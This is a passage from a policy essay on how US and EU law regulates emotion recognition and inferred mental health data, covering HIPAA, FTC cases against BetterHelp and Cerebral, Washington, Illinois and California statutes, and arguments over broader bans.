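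Even inside the hospital, HIPAA allows more sharing than many patients expect. Staff can use the label for treatment without asking her, and can send an insurer what it needs to pay the bill. The hospital may also disclose information under a court order or to prevent a serious and imminent threat. HIPAA gives psychotherapy notes extra protection, but only if the therapist keeps them separate from the rest of the record, so an automatic label in the main record doesn't qualify. Some survey participants feared that insurers or the police might obtain emotion inferences, and the law permits this in some circumstances.

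The Americans with Disabilities Act limits when employers with at least 15 employees can require medical examinations, which can include tests designed to reveal a mental disorder. The employer must show that the examination is related to the job and necessary for the business. The Act also protects people whom an employer wrongly believes to have a disability, so a worker dismissed over a false depression label might have a claim. But the worker would first have to find out that the label existed, and software that reports "low engagement" instead of depression may not look like a medical test.

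Congress has paid little attention to emotion recognition itself. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) found only one substantive congressional discussion of it after a hearing in 2020. In 2023, Senator Ron Wyden called the technology "bunk science" and supported the ban that the EU was then considering. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, June 2026) reported a proposal to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. This ban would cover some of the text that the AI Act's emotion rules leave out, but companies could still analyse that text for their own purposes.

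### Companies that shared mental health data

Where HIPAA doesn't apply, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023, it brought a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that asked new customers about their mental health. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to keep this information private, then shared customers' email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information with companies including Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds, and the settlement banned it from sharing health data for advertising.

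Even without emotion recognition, an email address on a list of BetterHelp customers suggested that its owner had sought therapy, and Facebook could use the list to find similar people and show them adverts.

In 2024 the FTC brought similar cases against Cerebral, an online mental health provider, and Monument, an alcohol treatment service. It alleged that Cerebral had passed on the data of nearly 3.2 million people through tracking tools on its website and apps. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million. An FTC rule also requires many health apps to notify users after a data breach, and in 2024 the agency revised it to make clear that sharing data without permission can count as a breach.

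These cases give people some reason to distrust mental health companies. But the FTC acts after a company has shared the data, and its strongest cases involve a broken promise. A company is harder to accuse of deception if its privacy policy says it will infer users' moods and use them for advertising, even if the policy is long and few users read it.

### State laws on health data and therapy

Some states have tried to cover the apps that HIPAA misses. Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health. It expressly includes health information that a company infers from other data with an algorithm. If an app infers from sleep, phone use, voice or text messages that a user is "likely depressed", that inference has the same protection as a diagnosis the user typed in.

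Washington's law requires companies to get consent to collect such data for anything beyond the service the user asked for, separate consent to share them, and a signed authorisation to sell them. Individuals can sue under this law, but not under a similar one in Nevada. Washington's law exempts data that HIPAA already covers and doesn't protect people in their role as employees, so it extends protection to apps but not to workplaces.

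Illinois took a different approach in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The statute bans anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also bars a licensed professional from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients therapeutically, produce treatment plans without the professional's review, or "detect emotions or mental states". The ban on detecting emotions has no exception for clients who consent. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

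A psychologist in Illinois therefore cannot use software to flag a client's low mood between appointments, even if the client asks for it and the psychologist checks every alert. A company that doesn't offer therapy can still sell the same client a watch that alerts them to stress. The law restricts the use of emotion recognition by psychologists, who have training and a duty of confidentiality, but not by companies that may have neither. The statute's list of licensed professionals also omits physicians, so the restriction does not appear to apply to a hospital psychiatrist.

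There is a case for the Illinois rule, since a therapist may trust a wrong reading over the client's own account, and clients may hide their feelings if they know software is analyzing them. But both problems also arise with psychiatrists. A rule that allowed detection at the client's request, and required that the client see the result first, would protect people from unwanted readings without taking the tool from those who want it.

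California's Senate Bill 903 would require a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice in mental health treatment. The bill was still a proposal in August 2026 (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). Requiring review is less restrictive than the Illinois ban on detection.

### California's ban at work

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using an AI surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state". It also bans collecting neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the nervous system.

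A surveillance tool can be any means of collecting employees' data, activities or communications other than direct observation by a person. The law doesn't require the data to be biometric, so it appears to cover software that infers emotions from emails and chat messages. The table compares the law with the EU ban.

| | EU AI Act | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Biometric data, such as voice, face or heartbeat | Any data the tool collects, including written messages |
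| People protected | Workers, students and applicants | Employees |
| Main exceptions | Medical reasons and safety | Safety, and some federal aviation and defence work |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of global annual turnover | $500 per violation, plus other remedies |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

The California date follows from the state's usual timetable, which the law firm Wiley describes in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

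Earlier versions of the bill, which appear in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), were much broader. They would also have restricted facial recognition, stopped employers from inferring workers' disabilities or religious beliefs, and let employees sue. Employers objected that the wording could cover ordinary security cameras and tools that detect tired drivers, according to Rosanes (2026), in *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace*. Legislators then narrowed the bill. Rosanes reports one lawyer's view that employees may still be able to bring claims on the state's behalf under a separate law.

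The final text does not define "emotional state" or "safety". An employer might argue that a depression score describes a medical condition rather than an emotional state. It could also claim that it monitors distress for safety reasons, to prevent violence or suicide. The Commission's guidelines require a certified medical device and rule out general wellbeing checks, but the statute does neither. Courts or regulators will have to decide how far the exception goes.

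Senate Bill 947, another of the laws signed that day, adds some protection against wrong labels. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), employers may not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other information.

### Whether to ban emotion recognition more broadly

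In a nationally representative US survey, Ingber and Andalibi (2025) found support for banning emotion AI across contexts, not only at work. Such a ban would be broader than the EU's or California's. The finding fits the low comfort the Michigan group found in its other surveys. Andalibi has called for the United States to regulate both emotion AI and emotion data. Some of the public support for a ban may reflect wider feelings about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of US adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI in general, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

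The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, also wants a ban in all contexts, as it told the Dutch data protection authority (EPIC, 2024). A complete ban has practical advantages, because nobody has to decide whether a worker's consent was genuine or whether a wellness scheme is really medical, and a company can't collect emotion data for one purpose and later use them for another. People would lose little from a ban if the technology works badly, and making it work better would also make it more useful for surveillance.

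That last argument leaves out patients who want their emotions read, and a nationally representative survey includes relatively few of them. Majority support is a good reason to stop employers from imposing emotion recognition on people, but a weaker one for stopping adults from using it on themselves.

In a joint opinion on the AI Act, Europe's data protection authorities called inferring emotions "highly undesirable" and said it should be prohibited, except for certain health and research uses. The evidence favours a similar rule that bans it at work, in schools and in decisions about insurance or detention, but allows it in health care that a patient has freely requested.

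People who have had a psychotic episode or lived with depression for years could help decide which uses the law should allow. It would be worth asking them, as a separate group, Ingber and Andalibi's question about bans, with a choice between banning a system, allowing it only at the patient's request, and allowing clinics to use it routinely.

### Text, wellness products and other gaps

The rules deal better with employers and with companies that sell or leak health data than with the act of inferring emotions. When a chatbot in the EU infers someone's mood from what they type, the GDPR regulates how the company handles the data, but people have to find out about the inference from privacy policies or by requesting their records.

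Some laws require companies to look for distress in users' text. New York requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and California requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with them. These laws address the risk of missing a user's distress, which most privacy rules ignore, but they also make some emotional monitoring compulsory. They would protect users better if they limited how long companies could keep the resulting labels and barred other uses.

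Wellness products benefit from the legal distinction between health and everyday life. A product that claims to detect depression may need approval as a medical device, while one that uses the same heartbeat data to report "stress" or "resilience" usually does not. The wellness label may be more accurate, given how poorly stress scores match people's feelings. But it can also place revealing data, such as a six-month record of bad nights, under weaker rules, especially in US states without a law like Washington's. The label does nothing for users who worry about who can see that data.

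Legal protection against manipulation is also weak. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities, but only where they distort someone's behaviour and this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An app that waits until a user is lonely to offer a $10 upgrade would probably not meet that threshold. Millions of such offers could still cost users a lot in total, and each user would see only an ordinary advert.
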